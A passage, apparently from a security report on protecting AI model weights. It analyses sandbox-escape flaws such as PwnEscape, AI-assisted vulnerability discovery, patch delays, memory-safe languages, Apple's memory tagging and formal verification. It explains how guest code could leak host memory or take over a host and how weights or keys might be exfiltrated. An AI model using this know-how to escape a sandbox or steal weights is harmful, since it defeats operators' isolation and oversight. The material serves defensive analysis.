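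Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* criticises Firecracker on different grounds. It argues that even if AWS fixes CVE-2026-5747, Firecracker will still have emulated virtio devices, where more capable AI models will keep looking for bugs. Edera has an interest in making these devices sound dangerous, because it sells a competing product that it says has none. Still, its argument fits this case, because the flaw was in PCI, an optional way of connecting devices, and operators who left it off were never exposed, whatever language the code was in.

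## A kernel flaw beneath the monitor: PwnEscape

Firecracker passes a guest's network packets to the host's kernel, so a guest can attack the kernel without first finding a flaw in Firecracker or KVM. In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo, a security researcher at pwn.ai, disclosed a kernel flaw that a guest could attack this way, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). He found it through a challenge that the cloud company Vercel launched in August. Vercel sells sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted code, and it offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of one.

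### How a guest's packets reach the host kernel

A packet is a small block of data with a header that gives its destination. The guest's operating system sends each outgoing packet to an emulated network card. The VMM passes it from the card to a TAP device, a network interface that exists only as software in the host kernel. The host kernel then treats it much like a packet from another computer. It reads the header, applies firewall rules, chooses a route and may split the packet into fragments.

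Operators have good reason to do this work on the host, because hostile code with root in a guest could switch off any rules the guest enforced. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes how Vercel does it. A customer's code runs in a container, inside a Firecracker microVM, on a physical machine that Vercel rents from AWS. A firewall on the host checks outbound connections against the customer's rules. It can also add credentials to a request, so the credentials never enter the microVM.

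Vercel treats the microVM, rather than the container, as the security boundary. When it announced the challenge, Vercel warned that isolation also depends on the host's network controls, because an AI agent might reach other systems over a network path that nobody had considered. PwnEscape instead let the guest attack the host itself through the networking code. That code is part of a microVM's trusted computing base, although it belongs to neither Firecracker nor KVM.

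### A header that changed after the check

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. A guest can save processor time by leaving the checksum unfinished and attaching instructions for what the host should calculate and where it should write the result. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the kernel did not check these instructions well enough.

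The flaw concerns IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. An IPv4 header is usually 20 bytes long and at most 60, and one field gives its length. Yibelo's packet was 28 bytes long, including a 20-byte header. After the kernel had examined and accepted the header, the packet's instructions caused it to write the checksum over the length field.

The header now appeared to be 60 bytes long, so the code that divides packets into fragments copied 60 bytes. The last 32 came from the host's memory next to the packet's data, and the kernel sent them where the attacker could read them. According to Yibelo, quoted in iTnews, different parts of Linux were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet.

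DesdeLinux's *PwnEscape* classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks some data, the data changes, and the program still relies on the old result. Zapscape was a similar mistake in KVM. Programmers can fix such an error by repeating the check after every possible change or by preventing the change. The kernel developers chose to prevent it, so the kernel now drops a packet if its instructions would put the checksum inside the IPv4 header. DesdeLinux counts five places in the code where the kernel makes this test.

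The flaw was about two years older than Januscape. Gerke traces it to Linux 2.6.27, from 2008, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*. He also reports that Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the patch, called the patch an additional safeguard, and that a fuller check of incoming instructions is still to come. Yibelo believes PwnEscape is the first of a new class of attacks on Linux networking. Timing errors of this kind are not new, but other networking code may trust the same instructions, so related flaws are plausible.

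### The leak at Vercel and the takeovers in the laboratory

The first reports made the flaw sound like Januscape. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) described a bug in KVM and repeated Yibelo's claim that an attacker in any guest could gain root on the host. Later accounts place the bug in the networking code and distinguish what he did on Vercel's systems from what he did on his own systems.

Yibelo read host memory on Vercel's production systems. Vercel confirmed the leak and, according to Gerke, put it at about 32 bytes per packet. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers took full control of a host only in their own laboratory, where their tests also crashed a server and its virtual machines. They had to change kernel memory as well as read it to take over the host.

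iTnews describes a later demonstration in which Yibelo ran code as root on the host from inside a Firecracker microVM. But he had launched Firecracker as root and without its jailer, so taking control of the Firecracker process gave him root on the host. In a normal deployment, the same step would have given him control of a process with few privileges.

The jailer might still offer less protection against this kernel flaw than against a bug in Firecracker. The kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, and an attacker who can change kernel memory may be able to remove them. Yibelo's demonstration didn't test this.

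AWS said in a bulletin on October 15 that the flaw did not affect Lambda, its container service Fargate, or EC2, which rents out machines. Vercel's hosts were EC2 machines, but Vercel rented them whole and ran Firecracker on them itself, so it was probably responsible for the host kernel. That would explain how AWS's statement and Vercel's leak can both be true. AWS listed kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Anyone who runs their own KVM hosts with this kind of network card needs to patch them.

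The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed the attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. The difference hardly matters for a sandbox in which an AI agent already has root. Either way, the attacker must already be running code in a guest, and Gerke notes that nobody can attack a Linux server this way just by sending it packets from the internet. Neither Clubic nor Cybernews found any confirmed malicious use.

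### What 32 bytes at a time could expose

At 32 bytes per packet, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 31 billion packets. A guest that sent 100,000 packets per second would need just over three and a half days, which is slow and conspicuous but not impossible. The bigger obstacle is that the attacker doesn't choose what the basic leak returns, which is whatever is next to the packet's data. Much of it would be old network traffic or repeated bytes, and it would not include weights that the machine had already moved to GPU memory.

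An encryption key is a much easier target. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so one or two packets could happen to contain all of it. Host memory might hold the key to a stored copy of the weights, a password for another machine, or credentials like those Vercel's firewall adds to requests. A thief with the storage key would still need the encrypted file, but a password might give access to that too.

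As with Januscape, the more direct danger is that an attacker gains control of the host. Even a confidential virtual machine can't protect keys that the host holds.

Operators can reduce both risks by running agents' sandboxes on machines that hold neither weights nor the keys to them. Some sandboxes also don't need a network connection, and a guest without a network card could not have sent the packets that PwnEscape requires.

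### Bounds checks and misplaced trust

A language with bounds checks could have stopped the over-read. Safe Rust code usually receives data as a slice, a reference that includes the data's length, and cannot copy 60 bytes from a 28-byte slice. Aborting the copy inside the kernel might still have crashed every guest on the machine, but the attacker would not have seen the neighbouring memory.

Even this protection depends on the length of the slice. The kernel often keeps a packet in a larger buffer, with room to add more headers. Yibelo describes the 32 bytes as outside the packet's logical data, but they may still have been inside the buffer. If a Rust programmer had given the copying code a slice of the whole buffer, Rust would have allowed a read anywhere within it.

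Kernel developers had discussed this distinction in the same checksum function ten months before the fix. A contributor proposed rejecting any checksum that started before the packet's current data. Willem de Bruijn replied on the kernel mailing list in December 2025 that he doubted this was truly out of bounds as long as the access stayed within the buffer, and that some code did it on purpose. The proposal concerned a different condition from the one in PwnEscape, and there is no evidence that it would have prevented the attack.

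Bounds checks would not have stopped the checksum write, because it changed a byte inside the packet, where the kernel was allowed to write. The mistake was that the kernel still treated the header as valid after the write.

One of Rust's rules could help with this. While a program holds an ordinary reference to some data, the compiler normally rejects code that would change the data. A programmer could define a "checked header" type that keeps such a reference to the packet. The kernel would then have to give up the checked header before writing the checksum, and check the packet again to get a new one. But the compiler would still accept the code if the programmer copied the length into an ordinary number or reread it from the packet without a check.

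### Why containers are weaker still

PwnEscape followed several kernel flaws that had led security companies to recommend microVMs over containers. One of these flaws, Copy Fail, allowed an ordinary process to change files in the host's page cache. All containers on a host share that cache, so a change made from one container reaches the others. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, says an attacker could use Copy Fail to gain root and escape from a container. The cache may also hold weights, which an attacker with root could read.

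E2B, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, argued that Copy Fail did not affect its customers because each sandbox has its own microVM and kernel. An attacker would need a Firecracker escape as well as the kernel bug. In Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security company Depthfirst says that containers are no longer a safe boundary and recommends moving untrusted code to microVMs.

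E2B's argument holds for a bug like Copy Fail, which an attacker can use only against the kernel their own code runs on, but not for PwnEscape. The code vulnerable to PwnEscape is in the host's kernel and processes the guest's packets, so the attacker doesn't need a bug in Firecracker.

MicroVMs are still a better choice than containers. A process in a container makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, so it can try to exploit flaws in many parts of that kernel. A microVM's guest has access to much less, mainly KVM and the code behind its few devices. Ed Woodruff, a security engineer who makes videos as Low Level, points out that Hyunwoo Kim has found four vulnerabilities in KVM, but argues that the Linux kernel as a whole contains orders of magnitude more. PwnEscape shows that a fair comparison also has to count some of the networking code on the microVM's side, which reduces the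 microVM's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

### What it costs to find such a flaw

According to Clubic, the researchers found PwnEscape in three days and spent less than $700 on queries to AI models. They used their own experimental system, Omega-Pwn, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning. People directed the search, tested the hypotheses and confirmed the results, and the $700 doesn't include their time.

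Vercel's chief technology officer had less success when he tried the same sandbox with an open-weight model. According to ITPro, the model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but did not escape. The difference might be due to the model, the people or luck, and two attempts are too few to tell which.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, gives a better idea of the full cost because it includes the failed runs. The company ran Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times. The search found a 27-year-old flaw, the oldest Anthropic had found by then, which an attacker could use to crash a server with two packets. VentureBeat puts the cost of the search at about $20,000 and that of the successful run at less than $50. The lower figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which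 run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other, less serious findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding.

AI systems can also examine code that people have had little reason to read. The security company XBOW used one to find a flaw in Linux code written for IBM mainframes. A virtual device added in recent kernels made this code reachable on ordinary x86 computers for the first time. Cybernews reports that human reviewers would have dismissed the flaw as too weak because it allowed a write of only 16 bytes, but XBOW's system used it to gain root access. Jacob Krell told SC Media that tools for scanning such code had become cheaper by an order of magnitude, and he expects more old bugs to surface.

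A search takes even less effort when the attacker knows where to look. Adel Ka, who works on security at Perplexity AI, reported rediscovering PwnEscape in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's bounty notice. The single word "VirtIO" was enough of a hint for Ka's AI assistant. Yibelo replied that the task had become much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists.

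Vercel paid Yibelo $50,000, the most it offered for a single report and about 70 times the cost of the queries. Some engineers thought this was too little for a flaw that affected so many companies, and one claimed that criminals would pay $1 million. Vercel's chief technology officer agreed that the reward was low and suggested a shared fund for flaws that affect the whole industry.

Depthfirst counted 5,976 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel from January until about September 2026, or more than 20 a day. The count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security. It also doesn't show how many AI found. Operators still have to work out which few of these flaws could let an attacker out of a guest or container, and those can be hard to recognize. PwnEscape, for example, looked like a minor error in a checksum.

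### From a published fix to a patched host

According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's post on Mythos Preview, the company expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, although attackers may benefit more at first. This expectation is reasonable because developers can run the same models on their own code before they release it, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it.

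PwnEscape partly supports this view. Yibelo reported the flaw, Vercel warned other affected companies, and the fix entered the kernel's networking code on October 8, before the technical details came out. But the search had taken three days, while the fix took several weeks of work with the kernel's maintainers. The fix reached the main kernel source on October 14. By the end of the month, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released patched kernels, as had Red Hat for some products, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs.

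Operators then have to restart every host, which interrupts the guests. Clubic reports that the hosting company Netcup began restarting its hosts, while its competitor Hetzner installed a temporary filter in the kernel.

Fixes for Dirty Frag, which Kim disclosed on May 7, arrived at a similar pace, even though a working exploit was public. Dr. Web's *Dirty Frag und Copy Fail* (2026) lists patches from AlmaLinux on May 8, Red Hat on May 13, Debian on May 18 and SUSE on May 19. AWS published its first bulletin, *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), the day Kim disclosed the flaw. In a later bulletin, AWS (2026) promised new system images for two of its container services by May 19 and patches for Fargate in all regions by May 25, 18 days after the disclosure. AWS's machine learning images were also vulnerable.

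A large operator can move faster if it builds its own kernels. *Patch-Kampagne für CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape)*, from the French cloud company OVHcloud, describes how the company patched tens of thousands of hosts, with about a million virtual machines, in one week. Its own test had crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes. Rather than wait for official packages, it adapted the fix to its own kernel. It also rejected live patching, which avoids a restart by changing a running kernel, because a kernel that permits such changes is less well protected against intruders and the company feared that live patching would make its machines unstable.

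AI also helps attackers during this delay. Once a fix is public, anyone can read it to find the flaw, and Depthfirst says frontier models can now write an exploit for a disclosed bug at the first attempt. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Many of those reports were new, so the figure is weak evidence of how long the fixes eventually took. But it shows that AI can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, and the defenders' advantage depends on those repairs.

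A laboratory that runs its own hosts can shorten the last part of the delay, because it doesn't have to arrange restarts with outside customers. But it needs enough spare GPUs to keep its models in service while the hosts restart.

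## What changing the language achieves: Android, Rust in Linux and Apple's memory tagging

Safe Rust might have stopped the memory errors in Januscape and PwnEscape, but individual cases can't show how many flaws changing the language prevents across a large system. Android, Google's operating system for phones, has the longest public record of such a change. Google began moving Android's new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and has published results since 2022.

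### Android's figures

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. The share fell to 35% in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*, and to 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of 70% (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. These shares cover all of Android's code, including code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe.

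The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their falling share was not simply a result of other flaws becoming more common. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on a count of 27 by September.

The shares and counts imply that Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. Google has modelled a codebase similar to Android's that doubles in size every six years. At that rate, 70 vulnerabilities would grow to about 125 in five years. Other flaws therefore seem to have grown about as fast as the code, while memory errors fell by more than four fifths. This fits the limits of memory-safe languages, whose compilers don't reject most logic errors.

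Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares memory vulnerabilities per million lines of code. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google has found one, or 0.2 per million. It was an out-of-bounds write in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. On most devices, an attacker could not have exploited it. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with guard pages that no program may touch, so the overflow would have caused a crash.

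This rate is very uncertain because it is based on one flaw. But even if Google had missed nine others, the rate would be 2 per million, still 500 times lower than for C and C++.

About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe code. If those lines were as prone to memory errors as C, they would contain about 200 of them. Vander Stoep isn't sure why there are fewer, but thinks the checks Rust still applies to unsafe code, the wrappers around it and closer review probably all help.

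Google also found that developers work faster in Rust. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. They roll back changes for many reasons besides security, so the lower rate suggests that Rust also prevents some ordinary mistakes.

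### Why old code can stay

The number of memory errors in Android fell even though Google did not rewrite most of its code. In 2024, most of the code was still in memory-unsafe languages, and the amount of such code was still growing. Errors fell because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so the total shrinks if developers stop adding new ones.

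Google models this as exponential decay, using an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years taken from Android and the Chromium browser. At that rate, about a third of the remaining flaws disappear each year, and after five years a piece of code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than when it was new. A longer lifetime, from a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, gives a factor of 3.4.

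Suppose a system written in C++ contains 1,000 undiscovered memory errors. Each year, people find and fix 330 of them, and new code adds another 330, so the total never changes. The developers then switch to a memory-safe language for all new code and leave the old code alone except for repairs:

| Years after the switch | Errors remaining | Errors found that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 330 |
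| 1 | 670 | 330 |
| 2 | 449 | 221 |
| 3 | 301 | 148 |
| 4 | 202 | 99 |
| 5 | 135 | 67 |

If developers switched languages for only half of their new code, the total would level off at about 500. The result depends on which language they use for new code, which they can change much sooner than they could rewrite a whole system. Google therefore concentrates on making Rust work smoothly with existing C++.

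The model's weakness is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that someone has found. Old code may look safe partly because few people examine it. Januscape survived for about 16 years, which only one flaw in 600 would do if the average lifetime were 2.5 years, or about one in 50 with the longer lifetime. A system as large as Linux should have a few flaws that last this long, so they don't refute the model. But an AI system that searches neglected code could find flaws that are missing from the measured lifetimes. The announcement of Linux 7.0, quoted in LWN (2026), suggests that AI tools will keep finding unusual cases "for a while".

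Android's recent bulletins are also a reason for caution. Google fixed 25 flaws of all kinds in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November. November's most severe flaw was an out-of-bounds write in a C++ file that creates preview images, and an attacker could exploit it without the user doing anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) notes that the file has a copyright date of 2017, but that nobody has said when the flaw entered it, so the flaw may be newer than the file. One month's total also can't show whether the long decline in memory errors has ended.

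### Is it really the language?

Android's Rust code differs from its C++ in more than language. For one thing, it is younger, which by Google's argument should make it worse, because new code has more flaws per line. But people have also had less time to find those flaws. If flaws have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, people would find about 55% of those in a piece of code within two years. About half of the flaws in two-year-old Rust code could therefore still be undiscovered, which is far too few to explain a thousandfold gap.

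Attackers may also have paid less attention to Rust, so the true gap between Rust and C++ could be smaller than the published one. A researcher who wants to break into a phone has good reason to start with the C++ code, where flaws are more common. Vander Stoep doesn't measure how much effort goes into attacking each language. Some of Google's Rust, such as the image and font readers in Chromium, does handle hostile input, though.

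Google has only partly ruled out the possibility that better programmers write the Rust code. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. Those controls apply to the review and withdrawal figures but not to the count of vulnerabilities. They also don't account for the choice of task. A developer might use Rust for a new, self-contained component and C++ for a difficult repair to an old one, and the repair would be more likely to go wrong in any language.

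Another problem is that the figure for C and C++ is historical. Google has also worked on making its C++ safer, and newer C++ may have fewer than 1,000 errors per million lines. Google acknowledges that this work may explain part of the fall in memory errors.

Even together, these objections don't come close to accounting for a thousandfold difference, unless attackers have almost ignored Rust. The direction of the effect is also expected, because Rust's compiler rejects the errors in question. The exact ratio is much less certain, particularly because Google is assessing its own strategy.

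US agencies recommend the same change. The National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance in June 2025, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the "most comprehensive mitigation" for this type of flaw. The guidance also covers the obstacles, and CISA's *Memory Safe Languages* lists library support, tools and developer training among the needs of organisations that run critical infrastructure. An earlier report by CISA and the FBI, cited by Cybersecurity Dive, found that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages.

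### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux is one of those projects. In December 2025, its leading developers agreed that Rust was "a core part of the kernel" and no longer an experiment, according to LWN's *The (successful) end of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025). They removed the experimental label in Linux 7.0, released in April 2026.

Rust still makes up less than half a percent of the Linux kernel's combined C and Rust code. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, daroc (2026), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, counted 19.2 million lines of C and 89,286 lines of Rust in version 6.19, excluding blank lines and comments. The amount of Rust had more than doubled since the previous version, but most of the increase came from an outside library that the developers copied in. Without such imports, the kernel's Rust code more than quadrupled in a year, according to ojeda (2026), who leads the effort to bring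 Rust into Linux.

Developers use Rust mostly for new drivers, including ones for GPUs, networks and storage, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026). The KVM code behind Januscape and the networking code behind PwnEscape are still in C. One obstacle to wider use is that Linux supports some processors that have no suitable Rust compiler. If developers wrote an essential part of the kernel in Rust, the kernel would no longer build for those processors. In a discussion of another line count, by tux3 (2026), ojeda said developers could get around this by maintaining a second version in C, if they thought it worth the work. He hoped that by 2027 GCC, the compiler most of those processors depend on, would be able to build the kernel's Rust code for at least one major type of processor.

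This obstacle matters less for KVM on Intel and AMD machines, where KVM is an optional part of the kernel and Rust compilers are available. The main drawback there would be having to replace code that already works.

The kernel's Rust code received its first CVE, CVE-2025-68260, in December 2025. The flaw is in the Rust version of Binder, a driver that passes messages between parts of Android. Two tasks could change the same list at the same time, an error called a data race. Safe Rust rules out data races, so the faulty access must have involved unsafe code. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68260*, the fix was to remove items directly from the original list. Red Hat's *Bug 2422751 (CVE-2025-68260)* (2025) rates the flaw as medium.

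It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* points out that the kernel's developers announced the Rust flaw alongside more than 150 flaws in C code. That comparison makes Rust look better than the evidence supports, because version 6.18, the first with the affected driver, had about 528 lines of C for every line of Rust. If the two languages had equally many flaws per line, a batch with 150 C flaws would contain about 0.3 Rust flaws on average. A single flaw is too little evidence to show which language did better, although this one is less harmful than many C flaws if, as It's FOSS maintains, it can only cause a crash.

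Kernel developers also still write a lot of new C, whereas the worked example assumes that developers stop writing it. Between versions 6.18 and 6.19, the kernel gained about 181,000 lines of C and 53,000 of Rust. New C code will keep adding memory errors as fixes remove old ones.

### Memory tagging

Hardware can make some errors in existing C code harder to exploit. In 2019, the chip designer Arm published the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). When a program requests a block of memory, the allocator labels the block with a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer to it. The processor compares the two tags whenever the program uses the pointer, and if they differ, the program crashes.

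Memory tagging catches both common kinds of memory error, buffer overflows and use-after-free. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the end of one block fails when it reaches the next. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an old pointer's tag no longer matches. On a processor that supports it, tagging might have turned the use-after-free in Januscape into a crash without any change to KVM's code.

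Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* says the company tested MTE and found it too weak to stop a determined attacker. In one mode, the processor reports a tag mismatch only after a delay, which an attacker could exploit. The original design also left some memory, including global variables, untagged and did not check access to it. An attacker who learns a tag can also get past the check, and researchers had shown that they could work out tags on Google's Pixel phones from the way the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

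Arm published an improved version of its memory tagging in 2022, and Apple built Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) around it. MIE checks tags immediately and all the time. Apple's allocators also keep different types of data in separate areas, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace one kind of object with another. The allocators rely on tags only for small blocks within an area, because each check takes time. Further measures keep the tags secret. The iPhone 17 was among the first devices to have MIE.

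Apple's attack team worked on the design of Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to adapt real attacks that spyware companies had used against iPhones, including six that Apple describes step by step, and could not make any of them work again. This is strong evidence that MIE stops those particular attacks, but the testers worked for the company that built it.

Apple acknowledges that memory tagging misses some errors, such as an overflow that stays inside one block of memory. If a program keeps a user's name and access rights in the same block, an overlong name can still overwrite the rights, because both have the same tag. PwnEscape may have been similar, since the 32 bytes it leaked could have come from the packet's own buffer.

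### The exploit against Apple's M5

MIE also protects Macs with Apple's M5 chip. On May 14, 2026, the small security company Calif announced what it believed was the first public exploit to corrupt a Mac's kernel memory despite MIE. A researcher found the flaws on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. The exploit gives root access to an attacker who has an ordinary user account on the Mac.

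Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise. The work shows what experts can do in a week with a strong model, but it isn't evidence that the model could have done it alone.

Calif described the two flaws in July, in *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, after Apple had fixed them. Both are in code that connects a Mac to a file server, and exploiting either requires a hostile server. In the first, CVE-2026-64704, the Mac sends one type of request and the server returns the response to another. The kernel relies on the type given in the response, so it treats its own record of the request as a different type of object, an error called type confusion. In the second, CVE-2026-64699, the server reports success but sends no data. The kernel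 then gives the user the whole reply buffer, including whatever that memory contained before.

In one mistake, the kernel reads its own record through a valid pointer but misinterprets the contents. In the other, it reads a buffer that it is allowed to read but that still holds old data. Neither begins with the kind of access that tags are meant to catch. Calif combined the two to gain control of kernel memory and planned to explain the remaining steps at the Black Hat security conference on August 5.

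A memory-safe language would have helped earlier. Safe Rust doesn't let a program treat one type of object as another on the basis of a message, and it doesn't let a program read uninitialized memory. The programmer could still have trusted the server's label or the wrong length, but the result would probably have been an error message or a buffer full of zeros. The advantage of tagging is that Apple can apply it to C code that nobody has time to rewrite.

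To use the exploit, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the Mac, and Calif demonstrated it only on macOS 26.4.1. Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, released on July 27 according to Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026). Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit Circumventing M5 Memory* (2026) called the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the exploit exaggerated and considered bypassing MIE the real achievement. One success also doesn't show that MIE is ineffective. Calif says it found this route by accident and that the two flaws are especially, though not uniquely, powerful when combined, so a more typical pair might not have been enough. A fairer measure would be how many kernel flaws an attacker now has to discard before finding two that work, but nobody has published that number.

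### What this means for servers that hold weights

No cloud company or AI laboratory appears to have published figures like Android's for the servers that hold weights. Android's figures come from one company, which employs many of the developers and can decide which language they use. A server combines a Linux kernel, firmware, GPU drivers and serving software from many organisations, each of which chooses its own languages.

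Rust code could also have a higher rate of memory errors on a server, because a VMM handles memory that a hostile guest can change at any time, and most of Android's Rust code doesn't. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines in 2020, so its 2026 memory bug alone gives it a rate of 20 per million lines, 100 times Android's. Each rate depends on a single flaw, and Firecracker is in this comparison only because it had one, so the difference may mean little.

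A lower error rate also protects weights less than it might seem to. Google benefits from every flaw it prevents, because it has fewer to fix and attackers have fewer ways into billions of phones. But a state that wants one laboratory's weights needs only one set of flaws that lets it reach them. In the worked example, 135 memory errors remain after five years, and such a state could fund a search for them.

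Changing the language is therefore most useful where an operator can replace a whole component that attackers can reach, such as the VMM or firmware, instead of waiting for old code to improve. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes how the company added a DNS parser written in Rust to the Pixel 10's modem because the modem has to process untrusted data. Server firmware also runs with high privileges, and Vander Stoep notes that many other protections don't work well in firmware.

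MIE depends on Apple's chips and operating systems, so it cannot protect a Linux host with an Intel or AMD processor. If similar tagging were available there, a blocked attack on the kernel could still crash the host and every guest on it. A laboratory mainly concerned about theft would usually accept having to restart a server to prevent one, because it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights.

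## Less code and proofs about it: seL4 and the AWS Nitro System

Januscape, PwnEscape and the Firecracker bug all began with logic errors, which memory-safe languages do not prevent. Developers can make such errors rarer in the trusted computing base by removing code from it or by proving mathematically that the remaining code is correct. The developers of the seL4 microkernel showed that such a proof was feasible for a real kernel. AWS has used both methods in the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath the virtual machines it rents out.

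### How a proof about code works

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible case, whereas tests cover only the cases someone tries.

Suppose a hypervisor must never let one guest read another guest's memory. A team might start with the rule that each frame of the machine's memory belongs to at most one guest, and each guest's page tables lead only to its own frames. The team proves that the rule holds when the machine starts, and that if it holds before any hypervisor operation, it still holds afterwards. The rule must therefore hold after any sequence of operations.

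One of those operations gives guest A a new frame. If the programmer forgot to check whether the frame already belongs to guest B, the team can't complete the proof, because the operation breaks the rule whenever B owns the frame. A test would find the mistake only if someone thought to try that case.

But this rule is too weak. When B shuts down, the hypervisor can give B's frames to A without breaking the rule, and A can then read whatever B left in them. A stronger property, noninterference, limits what an observer can learn. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates it with two machines that each have a public and a private register (a small storage slot in a processor). The public registers match, so an observer who sees only those can't tell the machines apart. A program then sets the public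 register to 1 on only one machine, depending on the private value. The observer can now tell the machines apart and has learned something about the private registers.

For guests A and B, noninterference means that if two machines look the same to A and differ only in B's data, they must still look the same to A after every operation. A hypervisor that passed B's old data to A would violate this, so it has to erase each memory frame before reusing it.

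A proof can also catch logic errors that a Rust compiler would accept. To prove that KVM never uses freed memory, its developers would have had to show that KVM reuses a shadow page only when it is the right one. Matching frame numbers do not guarantee that, so the attempt would probably have exposed the mistake behind Januscape.

### seL4

A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs on top of it. According to the seL4 project's timeline, Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein began the verification project in 2004. They wanted a kernel at most 10% slower than the fastest at the time.

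By 2009, the team had proved that the kernel's C code always follows its specification, which implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools.

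At the same rate, KVM's 120,000 lines would take about 345 person-years to verify, and QEMU's 1.4 million about 4,000. These estimates are very rough because later teams can reuse the tools, but larger programs have more interactions between their parts, and nobody designed KVM or QEMU to be easy to verify.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, boot code, assembly code and compiler were correct. A faulty compiler could turn correct C into incorrect machine code, but the team later removed the need to trust the compiler. Heiser explains on his blog, microkerneldude, that automated tools translate the C code and the executable into a common form, which lets the team show that whatever it proved about the C also holds for the executable. The proof still assumes that the hardware is correct. The correctness proof also doesn't cover how long the kernel takes to do things, so it doesn't rule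 out leaks through timing.

A server that ran seL4 instead of Linux would still need a GPU driver and a serving program. The kernel could isolate them from other programs, but a flaw in the driver would expose any weights the driver could access.

### What AWS moved off the host

On AWS's older servers, a privileged part of the system called Dom0 handled devices for the guests and ran on the same processors as they did. AWS moved Dom0's functions to separate hardware one at a time. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* dates the first machines without Dom0 to 2017.

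The replacements are Nitro Cards, small computers inside the server with their own processors and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle networking, storage and commands from AWS's management systems. Each guest exchanges data directly with the cards. The server's main processors run only the guests and a reduced hypervisor based on KVM. This hypervisor has no networking code, no general-purpose file system and no shell for an administrator to type commands into.

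PwnEscape worked because the host's kernel processed the guest's packets. On a Nitro host, a Nitro card processes them, which may be why AWS reported EC2 as unaffected. AWS can also replace the hypervisor while guests keep running, so it doesn't need the restarts that slowed other operators' response to PwnEscape.

The hypervisor waits for commands and never contacts another component first. AWS's *Passive communications design* treats any attempt to do so as a sign of a flaw or a break-in, and the system alerts operators. This makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over the hypervisor to send weights out of the machine. It may not stop an attacker who also controls a guest on the machine, because they could copy the weights into that guest and send them over its network connection.

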